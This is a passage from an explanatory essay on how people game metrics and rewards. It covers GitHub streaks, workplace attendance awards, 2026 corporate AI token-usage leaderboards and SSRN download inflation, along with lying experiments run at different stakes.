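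Moldon and colleagues think the single contributions were unlikely to be useful or of high quality, but they can't show this because they counted contributions without examining their content. A single commit may contain a day's careful work or a corrected comma. Measuring the harm would require comparing the code itself, for instance by checking how often other programmers later had to undo it.

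The study may also miss the most blatant gaming. Developers can edit commit dates to invent a streak of any length. The researchers excluded accounts with more than 100 impossible dates and assumed that the remaining developers rarely edited dates.

The size of the effect is uncertain for two more reasons. GitHub removed the counters for every user on the same day, so there was no comparison group. It also kept a coloured calendar of each user's daily activity, so people still had some reason to look busy. The counter carried no prize, but the stakes may not have been small, because employers sometimes look at GitHub profiles when they hire.

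About 1,600 of the developers had copied a template for a challenge to write code on 100 days in a row. Many of them gave up their streaks as soon as the counters disappeared. Others reached 100 days and stopped before day 105. GitHub gave no reward for the hundredth day, so a threshold can affect people even when it is only a goal they have adopted, like the unpaid goal in the word experiment.

Moldon and colleagues also argue that developers had been imitating their friends. Before the removal, 38.6 percent of developers with a streak of at least eight days had a mutual connection to another such developer, compared with 26.5 percent a year later. This comparison is misleading, because streaks had become rarer and the later figure counts only streaks from the preceding twelve months. On a correlation measure that runs from −1 to 1, the tendency of developers with streaks to be connected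 to each other barely changed for eight-day streaks (0.089 before and 0.091 after) but roughly halved for 32-day streaks (0.045 before and 0.021 after). Any imitation therefore seems to have involved the long streaks.

### The laundry's attendance award

An attendance award is a streak that restarts every month. In *Motivational Spillovers from Awards*, Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016) studied one that a manager introduced at one of five industrial laundry plants in the American Midwest. They compared that plant with the other four, using data from the twelve months before the award and nine months with it.

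According to SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, employees qualified if they had no unexcused absences in the month and never arrived more than five minutes late. At a plant-wide meeting, those who qualified put their names into a hat, and the previous winner drew one name for a $75 gift card. After six months, the manager held another draw, for a $100 card, among employees whose record had been perfect throughout.

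The chance of winning the $75 monthly card was about one in fifteen, so a ticket was worth about $5, or 25 cents per shift for somebody who worked 20 shifts a month. If fifteen people had also qualified for the $100 card, that draw would have added about $1 a month, and more if fewer had qualified.

The rule paid $5 for a full month of punctual arrivals, not 25 cents for each one, so the value of being on time changed during the month. On the last shift, an employee with a perfect record could lose the whole $5. On the first shift, the employee still had 19 more shifts to be on time for. If the chance of being on time for each was 95 percent, the chance of being on time for all 19 was about 38 percent, so being on time for the first shift was worth about $1.90. After one late arrival, being on time was worth nothing for the rest of the month, apart from any benefit to the employee's reputation.

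The award made previously unpunctual employees more punctual, but it also led employees to game the exact terms of the rule. Pierce explained in Canadian HR Reporter's *Free rewards can be costly* that the number of people arriving four minutes late rose sharply. Employees also called in sick more often on the morning of a shift to avoid being marked late. Those who lost their eligibility went back to their old attendance habits.

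The sick calls are the clearest case. Someone who is ten minutes late misses ten minutes of work, while someone who calls in sick misses the whole shift. The plant would surely prefer the late arrival, but the award's rules favored the sick call. This reversed ranking is what makes a proxy hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Arriving four minutes late is a milder case, since the manager had said it counted as on time, and it was an improvement for someone who used to arrive twenty minutes late.

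Employees with above-average attendance before the award became 8 percent less efficient at their daily laundry tasks, which the award did not cover. They also became less punctual in periods when they were not eligible for it. *Motivational workplace award programs not as effective as thought* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2013) summarises a 2013 version of the research, which put the efficiency loss at 6 to 8 percent among employees who had perfect attendance or high productivity before the award. Overall, the award reduced the plant's productivity by 1.4 percent.

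The loss of efficiency is a side effect rather than gaming, because working more slowly did not improve anyone's chance of a gift card. Gubler and colleagues attribute it to a sense of unfairness, as the manager was now giving others a reward for what these employees had always done without one. The all-or-nothing rule doesn't explain why their punctuality became worse than before the award, because employees who lost eligibility had the same incentives as before and would be expected to return to their old habits. Something else must have reduced their own motivation. Only one plant had the award, so the cause may have been another change there, but that change would have had to discourage the punctual employees in particular.

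Gubler and colleagues conclude that even purely symbolic awards can lead to gaming, but their evidence doesn't quite support this because the award included a gift card. The evidence does show that people will game a rule when the expected payment is about $5 a month. They may have done so for the $5, for the recognition at the meeting, or because $75 is easier to imagine than a one-in-fifteen chance of winning it. To tell these explanations apart, some plants would have had to hold the meeting without the gift card.

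### Attendance awards without money, and with more of it

UCLA Anderson Review's *Awards as Incentives* describes an experiment in Californian schools that came closer to using a purely symbolic award. Carly Robinson, Jana Gallus and colleagues studied more than 15,000 students who had perfect attendance in at least one of three autumn months. In January they sent a randomly chosen group a letter promising an award for perfect attendance in February. Others learned that they had already earned an award for past attendance, and a control group heard nothing.

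Students who were promised an award had nearly the same number of absences in February as the control group, and about the same share had a perfect month. The symbolic reward had a clear threshold, but it did not affect attendance, either through honest effort or through gaming. Students who unexpectedly received an award for past attendance missed about 8 percent more days than the control group. In a follow-up study, adults who imagined winning such an award tended to think that they had been absent less than their classmates and that the school did not expect excellent attendance. The students may have drawn the same conclusions and felt free to miss a day.

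A larger payment also failed to improve attendance in a German supermarket chain. In *When Bonuses Backfire*, Alfitian, Sliwka and Vogelsang (2023) randomly assigned 346 apprentices in 232 stores to a money bonus, extra holiday or no bonus for one year. Apprentices earned one point for each month without an absence, and every three points brought €60 or a day off, according to Workplace Insight's *Attendance bonuses actually increase employee absence, claims new research*. Under the money bonus, a month without an absence was therefore worth about €20, several times as much as the laundry's ticket, and payment did not depend on a draw.

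The money bonus increased absence by around 50 percent, or more than five days per apprentice per year. The holiday bonus had no clear effect. We can't tell how many of the extra absences were due to genuine illness, but they were not a way to win the bonus, because apprentices lost that month's point for any absence. At the laundry, by contrast, calling in sick protected an employee's eligibility.

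In a later survey, apprentices who had been offered money said they would feel less guilty about staying away when they weren't ill. Alfitian and colleagues think the bonus changed what the apprentices regarded as acceptable, because an employer who pays extra for attendance seems to treat it as optional. The effect came mainly from the most recently hired, who knew least about what was normal in the job, and absence remained higher after the bonus ended. In the b/c model, the bonus raised the reward for coming to work but also lowered the lying cost of a false sick call, and the second effect was larger.

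## Workplace and online leaderboards

The score needed for a given place on a leaderboard depends on everyone else's scores, whereas a badge has a fixed requirement. If several people pad their figures, each of them has to pad more to keep the same place.

In 2026 several large technology companies ran contests of this kind at their own expense. They counted the tokens employees used with AI tools, and using AI heavily to raise that count became known as tokenmaxxing. The companies wanted employees to adopt the tools and do useful work with them. Token use was a convenient proxy for this, but an agent can use millions of tokens on a task nobody needs.

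### Meta's ranking

The best-known leaderboard was Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's Claude models. One Meta employee built it independently, according to Munis (2026) in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*. It covered the company's more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Neither the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nor the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, made the list.

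Meta employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to a figure from the news site The Information that Gergely cites in *The Pulse*. The total includes the output of agents that some employees left running to pad their figures. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, which colleagues could confirm by looking at the prompts. One engineer also blamed some outages on careless AI-generated code, though the carelessness may not have come from competing for a title.

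Gergely estimated the bill at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices and perhaps $100 million after discounts. At the price Munis used, $5 per million tokens, it would be about $300 million. These figures cover all the tokens, and nobody has established how many went on padding, so the cost of gaming is unknown.

The leaderboard went offline two days after The Information reported on it. A notice on the page said it was meant to be fun and was closing because someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down voluntarily, without a request from the company. Meta still tracked software engineers' token use on a separate, official dashboard.

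### How far ahead the top user was

Munis and The Decoder wrote that the top user "averaged" 281 billion tokens, while Gizmodo's *Cast Adrift, Meta Employees Have No Idea Who the Token Legend Is* and SemiAnalysis' *Tokenbudgeting* treat the figure as a total for the 30 days.

The 281 billion tokens were almost certainly the user's total for the period, not a daily average. Munis estimated that this user could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million, which is the price of 281 billion tokens at $5 per million. A daily average of 281 billion would add up to 8.4 trillion over the period, or 14 percent of everything the company used. It would also be more than nine times the rate of OpenAI's heaviest user, who used 210 billion in a week, or 30 billion a day.

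Dividing 60.2 trillion tokens by 85,000 employees gives a mean of about 708 million each. The top user used roughly 400 times the mean, or about half a percent of the company's total.

A ratio of 400 doesn't prove gaming. Many of Meta's employees don't write software, and a programmer who runs several agents all day could legitimately use hundreds of times as many tokens as someone who asks a chatbot a few questions.

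### Amazon's ranking

Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, ranked employees by their use of the company's AI coding tool, Kiro. Employees could also earn badges that appeared beside their names in the staff directory, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026). In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that employees were running AI on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. According to 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, some later admitted to a reporter that they had cheated deliberately.

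Amazon gave more than one reason for closing KiroRank. In an internal announcement, it called the project a success that had made people familiar with AI tools. But Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told employees that they had inflated their token use and raised the company's costs, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. He asked them not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". A spokesperson added that a group of employees had built the leaderboard and that it was never a formal or approved tool.

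Amazon now tracks "normalised deployments", a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This is closer to what the company wants, but somebody has to decide which code is meaningful, and developers could presumably split one useful change into several.

### Whether the rewards were symbolic

The titles and badges were nominally symbolic rewards. Amazon also told employees that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*).

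The employees had some reason to worry. Amazon had set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, and one employee cheated after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon says that it does not require teams to use AI and that it monitors tokens only to understand costs and efficiency. At Meta, the head of personnel had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and a new review system offered the best performers bonuses of 200 percent or more.

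Even a small chance that a manager looks at the ranking can give an employee who doesn't care about the title a good reason to game it. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a high rank will add $20,000 to a bonus, for an expected gain of $400. Padding takes very little of the employee's effort or money, since an agent does the work and the company pays for the tokens. In the b/c model, b is officially zero but $400 by the employee's estimate, and c is close to zero.

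How much people pad their figures suggests why they do it, since it takes less padding to stay off the bottom and avoid looking lazy than to reach the top and become a Token Legend. A Microsoft engineer who was fairly new at the company and worried about their job told Gergely that they inflated their usage to avoid looking lazy. They asked AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes they intended to throw away.

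Salesforce gave its engineers a tool that displayed a minimum expected spend on AI coding tools, which in one week was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Many engineers looked up what their colleagues were spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does this, the average rises even though nobody is trying to come first. If everyone aimed 5 percent above the last average, it would grow by 63 percent in ten rounds.

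Some people enjoyed the contest. The Amazon employee who began cheating after a poor review called maximising their usage "the most fun I've had at work", according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Many comments under the closing announcement asked for the leaderboard back, which suggests that people didn't take part only out of fear. The employee's account shows that one person can be motivated by both fear and enjoyment of the contest. They may also have had a third motive, because working out how to beat a scoring system can be fun whatever the score is for.

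Developments Today's *When AI adoption targets start shaping behavior* reports that Amazon restricted team-wide statistics to employees and managers. This change might have helped to separate these motives. If it hid people's figures from their peers but not from their bosses, padding for status should have fallen and padding for career reasons should have continued. Testing that would require usage figures from before and after the change.

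### The case for ranking people by usage

The companies had a reasonable problem to solve, since about 30 percent of developers trust AI output only a little or not at all, according to *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), an article for DORA, a research programme on software teams. A leaderboard gives doubters a fairly low-stakes reason to experiment. It can also identify heavy users who have found good methods that they could teach others. Conaway still thinks the drawbacks are larger, and mentions reports of developers who kept their best prompts from colleagues to outrank them.

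Bosworth gave the example of a Meta engineer who spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. But he gave no data, and a good engineer may use more tokens because they have more useful work to do. Scott Wu, whose company Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, called tokenmaxxing "directionally correct" but thought some companies had got carried away, according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026). Wu would rank people by output rather than by token use.

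The best example of a ranking that seems to have worked is the token leaderboard that Shopify, the online shopping company, built in 2025, when many developers were only starting to try AI tools. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were doing, and the company cut off access when somebody's spending suddenly jumped. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Gergely thinks Thawar's checks would have exposed padding and embarrassed the person responsible. If so, concern for status would have discouraged gaming, because people who want admiration have more to lose from being exposed. But most of the evidence that the scheme worked comes from Thawar, who helped to run it.

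One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the company's real aim was heavy AI use, because records of employees' work with AI could help train its next coding model. If so, some of the apparent waste served a purpose, and employees who raised their usage were less clearly gaming the measure. But this is a guess, and records of pointless tasks would probably make poor training data.

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use. Uber, which had spent its annual AI budget in four months, set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month. At $5 per million tokens, that buys 300 million tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta's top user consumed.

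### Download counts on SSRN

Interviews with a few employees can't show how much of the gaming was for career reasons. A study of academics comes closer because it covers many people and includes information about their careers.

SSRN is a website where social scientists post papers, often before publication. It shows how often people have downloaded each paper and publishes many top-ten lists. Authors can raise the count by downloading their own papers, which takes a few clicks. Edelman and Larkin (2015), in *Social Comparisons and Deception Across Workplace Hierarchies*, used these self-downloads to study deception.

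An earlier version of their research combined seven years of records of every SSRN download with the résumés of a random sample of authors, according to its abstract, which appears in Sykuta's *Economists More Ethical; US Researchers Not* (2009). If authors inflate their download counts to advance their careers, they should do it more when a career decision is approaching. If they do it because they dislike falling behind, how much they do it should depend on how their peers are doing.

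Edelman and Larkin found strong evidence that comparison with peers led authors to inflate their download counts, and limited evidence that career concerns did. According to Economic Logic's *Cheating with publication metrics on SSRN* (2009), suspicious downloads increased one or two years before an author changed jobs, but not before tenure decisions. Authors were also more likely to inflate a paper's count when this would make it much more visible, especially when it was close to a top-ten list. This resembles the rise in voting just before users earn a badge, since an extra download helps a paper most when it is in eleventh place.

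The study doesn't completely separate concern about status from concern about employment. Academics compete with their peers for jobs, so an author who falls behind may be worried about both. The tenure result is informative only if authors expect tenure committees to look at download counts, and many may expect publications and citations to matter far more.

The study may also undercount career-motivated gaming in particular. It relied on SSRN's records and rules for identifying suspicious downloads, and Economic Logic points out that these miss successful manipulation. Authors with a job at stake might be more careful to avoid getting caught.

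In the 2015 version, senior academics were more likely than junior ones to inflate their counts, particularly if they had been very successful. Two experiments with hypothetical scenarios supported this result. Edelman and Larkin argue that successful people lose more self-esteem when they compare badly with their peers. This fits a status motive, since a tenured professor has less to gain professionally from a few extra downloads. But they may also have less to fear from being caught, which would lower the cost c instead of raising the status value s. Ethical Systems' *High-Status, Successful Employees More Likely to Use Deception* also reports that the vast majority of full professors did not inflate their counts, even when their peers were ahead.

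Differences between disciplines suggest that the value of the reward mattered. Inflated counts were less common in economics than in finance, law and accounting. Economic Logic reports that economists give little attention to SSRN's figures and follow those of a rival service, RePEc, much more closely. An inflated SSRN count would therefore have been worth less to an economist, although the disciplines may also differ in their attitudes to cheating.

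Larkin also estimated how much salespeople at a software company would pay for recognition. Salespeople just short of qualifying for a club for top performers could get in by closing a deal early, but they lost some commission by doing so. Roberto (2011), in *Motivation power of peer comparison*, reports that they gave up nearly $30,000, or about 5 percent of their take-home pay. These figures imply annual pay of about $600,000. Membership may also have helped their careers, in which case $30,000 overstates the value of recognition alone.

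Career motives look stronger in a study of Stack Overflow by Lei Xu and two colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What makes geeks tick?* (2015). They compared users' activity before and after they found a new job, and separated contributions that raise a user's reputation from those that don't. They concluded that career concerns are an important reason for contributing. They studied contributions in general, not gaming, but their result suggests that unpaid points may have professional value.

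### A leaderboard for a hobby

Advent of Code, a free series of programming puzzles released every December, had a global leaderboard for the fastest solvers from 2015. Its creator, Eric Wastl, removed the leaderboard after ten years because it had become a major source of stress for him, the website's infrastructure and many users. He writes that people went far outside the spirit of the contest and that some even resorted to DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic so that others can't use it. Advent of Code (2026) still has no global leaderboard.

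A place on this leaderboard was about as close to a purely symbolic reward as exists outside a laboratory. It could have helped someone's career, since some people use the puzzles to prepare for job interviews and might mention a high rank to an employer. But no manager had set a target, and nobody risked a bad review for solving a puzzle slowly.

Wastl doesn't say what the attackers wanted. An attack might have been sabotage, like the French students' payments to lower a rival's score, or vandalism by somebody who didn't care about the ranking. His account is good evidence that an unpaid ranking can provoke extreme behaviour in some people, but he doesn't say how many people cheated, so we can't tell how common such behaviour was.

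### Who appears at the top

Suppose that 0.3 percent of Meta's 85,000 employees, or 255 people, padded their token counts. If all of them used more tokens than every honest colleague, they would fill the whole top-250 list. The list ranks employees by the same figure that some of them inflate, so it puts those people at the top and omits almost everyone else.

Company size also affects which cases get reported. At the same rate, a firm with 1,000 employees would have three people padding their counts, and a reporter might never hear of them. Extreme cases will therefore tend to come from very large organisations, even if their employees are no more inclined to cheat than anyone else.

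The top of a leaderboard is also a poor measure of how reward size affects gaming. If a better prize doubled the share of gamers to 0.6 percent, there would be 510 of them, but the list would still show 250 names, all of them gamers, as before.

Gaming can be expensive even when few people do it. If each of the 255 people added 20 billion tokens, together they would add 5.1 trillion, or about 8 percent of Meta's 30-day total. The mean would rise by 60 million tokens per employee, but the median would hardly move because the typical employee would have done nothing different.

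The list can also miss gaming. The Salesforce engineers who aimed slightly above the average would never have appeared in a top 250, and neither would the Microsoft engineer who only wanted to avoid looking idle. If a fifth of a company's employees padded their counts by 10 percent, the list might include none of them.

Edelman and Larkin avoided this problem by studying a random sample of authors instead of starting from SSRN's top-ten lists. An employer could similarly read the prompts of a few hundred randomly chosen employees and count how many had asked for work nobody needed.

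## Whether people cheat more when more money is at stake

The employees who padded their token counts may have wanted a title, a bonus or both, and nobody varied the rewards to find out which. In an experiment, researchers can change only the amount of money. Most of these experiments study lying, because researchers can easily give people a reason to misreport something simple and then multiply the payment.

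### The private die roll

In the most common experiment, a participant privately rolls a die, reports the number and receives a payment based on that number. At a dollar per point, someone who rolls a two can report a six and collect an extra $4, and nobody can prove that the report was false. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* explains that a six paid nothing in the original version, by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi. Later versions often pay the most for a six.

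The reports of a large group can show that some people lied, even though a single reported six can't. If 600 people roll a fair die and report honestly, each number should come up about 100 times. Suppose instead that 200 people report a six and only 40 report a one. Luck can't plausibly explain such a large difference. Nobody has a financial reason to claim a one falsely, so about 60 of the roughly 100 people who rolled a one must have reported a higher number.

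Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, put many such experiments on a common scale, the standardised report. Let π be the payment for a report, π_honest the average payment if everybody tells the truth, and π_max the highest payment. For reports that pay at least the honest average, the standardised report is

r = (π − π_honest)/(π_max − π_honest).

If a report is below the honest average, its difference from that average is divided by the distance between the average and the lowest payment. With a die that pays a dollar per point, the honest average is $3.50, and reports of one to six score −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The average score is 0 for an honest group and 1 for a group in which everyone claims a six.

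The scale measures how much of the available money a group takes, not how many people lie. A group would average 0.23 if 23 percent of its members always reported a six and the others were honest. It would also average 0.23 if about 70 percent added one point to any roll below six.

### Five hundred times the money

In the final 2019 version of the paper, Abeler and colleagues combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. The mean standardised report was 0.234, equivalent to an average reported die roll of about 4.1 instead of the 3.5 expected if everyone were honest. Participants passed up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

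The most a participant could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and people lied about as much whatever the amount. The distribution of reports did not change either, which is evidence against the idea that larger sums lead more people to lie but make each liar exaggerate less.

Even if people lie at the same rate, their lying costs the experimenter more when each lie pays more. If the highest report pays 10 cents more than the lowest, a standardised report of 0.234 costs the experimenter about 1.2 cents per person. If the difference is $50, the same report costs about $5.85.

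Many of these comparisons are between separate experiments, so the people who took part for $50 may have differed from those who took part for pennies. *High stakes* (Rahwan, Hauser and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to different stakes. *Dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2022), a thesis that reprints the study, gives the details. Each of 2,015 online workers thought of heads or tails, flipped a coin and reported whether the two matched. They did this ten times. The top prize, for reporting ten matches, was $0.10, $0.50, $5 or $50, depending on the group. The size of the prize had little effect on cheating, even though the largest was 500 times the smallest.

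The workers' expected winnings were smaller than the prizes. To enter a draw, workers had to report at least as many matches as another randomly chosen worker, and only one in five entrants won. The $50 prize was therefore worth at most $10 on average. That was still a substantial sum for people who would typically work for $1.40 an hour, according to an estimate that Rahwan cites.

The larger prize did change what people did afterwards. Workers who resisted cheating for the highest stakes later offered a smaller share of their winnings to charity. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that these workers felt they had already behaved well and earned the right to be less generous. But a smaller share of a $50 prize can be a larger donation, so they may not have been less generous.

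### Why lying might not rise with the payment

If each person had a fixed moral cost of lying, a payment 500 times as large should tempt more people to lie, unless very few have costs between a few cents and $50. The moral cost may instead rise with the payment, which the b/c model allows for.

People may care about looking honest as well as being honest. Abeler and colleagues tested this in 2016 by having participants draw from an urn with a high-paying and a low-paying outcome. In one version, 10 percent of draws paid the higher amount, and in another 60 percent did. Assuming that nobody who drew the higher amount claimed the lower one, the share of low drawers who lied was almost 30 percentage points larger in the second version. The lie was the same in both, so a purely moral objection to lying would not explain the difference. A concern for looking honest could, because a claim to have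 drawn the higher amount is more believable when most people really do draw it.

Participants also lied less when a computer recorded the true draw. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people dislike both lying and being seen as liars. In virtually every experiment, some participants reported even the lowest-paying outcome, whereas people who cared only about money would always report the highest-paying one.

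People may not cheat more for larger payments when they could be caught, because larger claims may attract more suspicion. An experiment by Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), which Rahwan describes, supports this explanation. Cheating changed little as the payment rose to $50 when experimenters had some chance of detecting a lie. But participants cheated more for larger payments when they only had to say whether an outcome matched a number they had thought of, which made lies impossible to detect.

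The online workers in Rahwan and colleagues' experiment also reported on their own thoughts, but ten times each. Although nobody could disprove any one report, an honest person would get ten matches out of ten only about once in 1,024 attempts. Workers who wanted to look honest therefore had a reason to claim fewer than ten matches, however large the prize. This may explain why their cheating did not rise with the prize as it had in Kajackaite and Gneezy's experiment.

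Workers who claimed the maximum felt more immoral a day after the task than immediately afterwards, although they had described themselves as less prone than others to feeling guilty. About 30 percent of the workers didn't return for the second survey, so this result covers only those who did.

### An experiment in which people lied less for more

Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, studied 560 people in Rennes. In each of 20 rounds, participants saw six closed boxes on a screen, which contained the numbers one to six in random order. They were supposed to report the number in the first box they opened, and their payment rose with the number they reported. The computer recorded what was really in the box, so the researchers could identify individual lies. The instructions promised anonymity and said that mistakes would not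 be punished.

One group could earn between €0.10 and €0.60 for a report, another between €1 and €6, and a third between €4 and €24. Some participants in each group also learned after every round how many of four other people had reported truthfully.

| Top payment | Reports that were lies, without information about others | Reports that were lies, with information | People who never lied | People who lied at every opportunity |
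|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.60 | 32.5% | 33.6% | 35.6% | 12.5% |
| €6 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 30.7% | 11.6% |
| €24 | 20.0% | 22.9% | 48.1% | 5.4% |

Raising the payment tenfold, from €0.60 to €6, made no significant difference to how often people lied. Raising it further to €24 reduced lying by about a third. After accounting for repeated reports by the same person and links between members of the same group, Le Maux and colleagues estimated that lying was 10.5 percentage points less common at the highest payment than at the lowest. The standard error was 4.2 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 2 and 19 points.

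Lying still cost the experimenters more at the highest payment. That group told about two-thirds as many lies as the €6 group, but each false point was worth four times as much. If the lies were about the same size in points, the experimenters lost roughly two and a half times as much money.

### How the same model can predict more lying or less

Le Maux and colleagues explain these results with a model in which a person weighs the gain from a lie against several costs. Let m be the payment for the truth and n the payment for the lie, and let x be the factor by which the experimenter multiplies both. The person lies if

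U(xn) − U(xm) > k + V(xn) − β.

U is the satisfaction from money, so the left side is the gain from lying. On the right, k is a fixed moral cost that differs from person to person, and V is a cost that grows with the payment claimed. β is the share of other people the person believes are lying. A higher β reduces the cost because lying seems more acceptable when others do it too.

Suppose a participant opens a three and could report a six, which pays twice as much. Suppose also that people's fixed moral costs are spread evenly between €0 and €20, and that everyone expects some others to lie, which lowers the cost by €4. With everything measured in euros, we only have to choose how quickly V grows.

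| Cost V of claiming a payment | Share who lie, top payment €0.60 | Share who lie, top payment €6 | Share who lie, top payment €24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the payment | 21% | 28% | 50% |
| 50% of the payment | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% of the payment | 20% | 17% | 8% |
| The payment squared, divided by 40 | 21% | 31% | 8% |

In the first row, a six pays €6. Lying brings in an extra €3 and the growing cost is €1.50, which leaves €1.50. Adding the €4 discount gives €5.50, so everyone with a fixed moral cost below €5.50 lies, or 27.5 percent of the group. When a six pays €24, the gain is €12 and the growing cost is €6, so half of the group lies.

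In the second row, V exactly offsets the extra money from lying, so multiplying the payments changes nothing. In the third row, V is slightly larger than the extra money, and lying falls. The fall is small between €0.60 and €6 and large between €6 and €24, because the first step adds only €5.40 to the top payment and the second adds €18. The results in Rennes have a similar pattern.

In *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty*, Balasubramanian and colleagues had online workers in India flip a coin six times for a payment per flip. Over-reporting rose as the payment increased from $0.50 to $3, then fell as it increased further to $5.

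The model can produce a rise, a fall, a flat line or a hump, so it cannot predict which will occur unless someone measures V separately. But it does make a prediction about people who open different boxes. Someone who finds a one gains more by claiming a six than someone who finds a five, and if satisfaction grows in proportion to money, that difference should grow with the payments. In the example above, the share of people who lie would differ between the two groups by 2 percentage points at the lowest payment and 80 at the highest.

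In the experiment, people who opened a one were more likely to lie than people who opened a five. The gap was 29.5 percentage points at the lowest payment, 35 at the middle one and 28.4 at the highest. Le Maux and colleagues infer that participants cared more about the numbers on the boxes than about the euros. If people judge each payment against the others on offer, a six is attractive because it is the best available, whether it pays 60 cents or €24. Multiplying every payment by forty would then add little temptation, but it may still increase guilt or the fear of looking greedy.

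The experiment can't show which deterrent to cheating grew stronger as the stakes rose. Participants may have felt worse about taking more money from the researchers, or felt grateful for a task that paid at least €4 for an honest answer. They may also have worried more about their reputation, since the computer could record what they had opened.

The evidence for β is somewhat better. Among participants who received no information about others, those who overestimated how many people were lying lied in 48 percent of rounds, compared with 13 percent for those who underestimated it. That gap could exist just because liars assume everyone else is like them. But the gap was smaller among participants who received the information, at 40 versus 28 percent, so correcting a mistaken belief seems to have changed what some of them did.

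### People who respond in opposite ways

Individuals may respond to the money even if average cheating stays flat as payments rise. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) offered the same people different amounts, in some cases more than €100, over many die rolls, and found four types. "Brazen liars" cheated for practically any payment, and "honest individuals" did not cheat even for large ones. "Corruptible individuals" cheated more as the payment rose, while "small sinners" tended to cheat less.

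Suppose a group of 100 people has 50 honest people, 10 brazen liars, 20 corruptible people and 20 small sinners. When €1 is at stake, all the brazen liars cheat, along with 5 of the corruptible people and 12 of the small sinners, for a total of 27. When €100 is at stake, all the brazen liars still cheat, along with 15 of the corruptible people and 2 of the small sinners, which is again 27. The cheating rate is the same, although about a fifth of the group has changed its behaviour.

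The effect of larger rewards also depends on the proportions of these types in the population. A firm that recruits people strongly motivated by money might employ many corruptible individuals and few small sinners. Larger bonuses would then increase cheating at that firm, even if they had no effect on a typical sample of students.

Most experiments can't detect "small sinners", who lie only when the stakes are low, or "corruptible" people, who lie only when the stakes are high, because each participant sees only one level of payment. In an experiment in Rennes, for example, the share of people who never lied was 12.5 percentage points higher at €24 than at €0.60. Some small sinners may have been honest at €24, but the comparison can't show whether a few corruptible people lied only at that payment.

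Brazen liars seem to be a small minority. In experiments with repeated coin flips, Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of participants always claimed the outcome that paid more. These people matter most when rewards are tiny, because they will lie for payments too small to tempt anyone else.

### Lying to another person

Larger gains increase lying in sender-receiver games, in which one participant advises another. Suppose option A pays the sender $5 and the receiver $6, while option B pays the sender $6 and the receiver $5. The sender, who alone knows these amounts, claims that one option will earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chooses. A sender who recommends B is lying to gain a dollar at the receiver's expense.

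Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig's 2019 review of 558 experiments, *The Truth About Lies*, compared sender-receiver games with coin flips, die rolls and a task in which people mark their own arithmetic puzzles. In 33 studies, researchers randomly assigned participants to a larger or smaller possible gain and kept everything else the same. The larger gain increased lying in the sender-receiver games but not in the other three tasks.

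This is good evidence that more money can produce more lying, but not that lying rises steadily with the amount. Studies that raised the gain by more, in absolute or relative terms, did not find a larger increase in lying. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that something other than the size of the gain must have contributed.

Le Maux and colleagues point out that a sender's lie also changes how much the sender earns compared with the receiver. If the sender's gain rises from $1 to $10 while the receiver's loss stays at $1, the lie is more tempting but also easier to excuse, because the gain is so much larger than the harm. Across all the sender-receiver experiments in Gerlach and colleagues' review, each extra dollar for the sender was associated with about one percentage point more lying, and each extra dollar lost by the receiver with about one point less. These estimates would predict no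 change in lying if both amounts rose by $10.

A victim's presence alone does not explain why these games differ from die rolls. Abeler and colleagues found almost a dozen experiments like the die roll in which the money came from another participant, and people behaved much as they did when it came from the researcher. But a sender in these games must choose between two explicit messages and tells any lie directly to the person it harms, so comparing the gain with the harm may be harder to avoid.

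### Sabotage for a larger prize

In a tournament, the amount at stake is the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's. Let this prize spread be W, and suppose that each unit of sabotage raises a contestant's chance of winning by p. If the cost again rises with the square of the amount, the best amount of sabotage is

pW/c.

Doubling the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes doubles the sabotage. Adding €10 to both prizes has no effect, because contestants get the extra €10 whether they win or lose.

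Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) found that sabotage in laboratory tournaments increased with the prize spread, the gap between the winning and losing prizes. Participants sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage". The name didn't affect anyone's earnings, so it presumably made sabotage feel more wrong. The French students who paid to lower each other's scores earned no extra money for ranking higher, so a desire for rank can produce some sabotage without a monetary prize, and a larger prize can add more.

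### Salespeople and the end of the quarter

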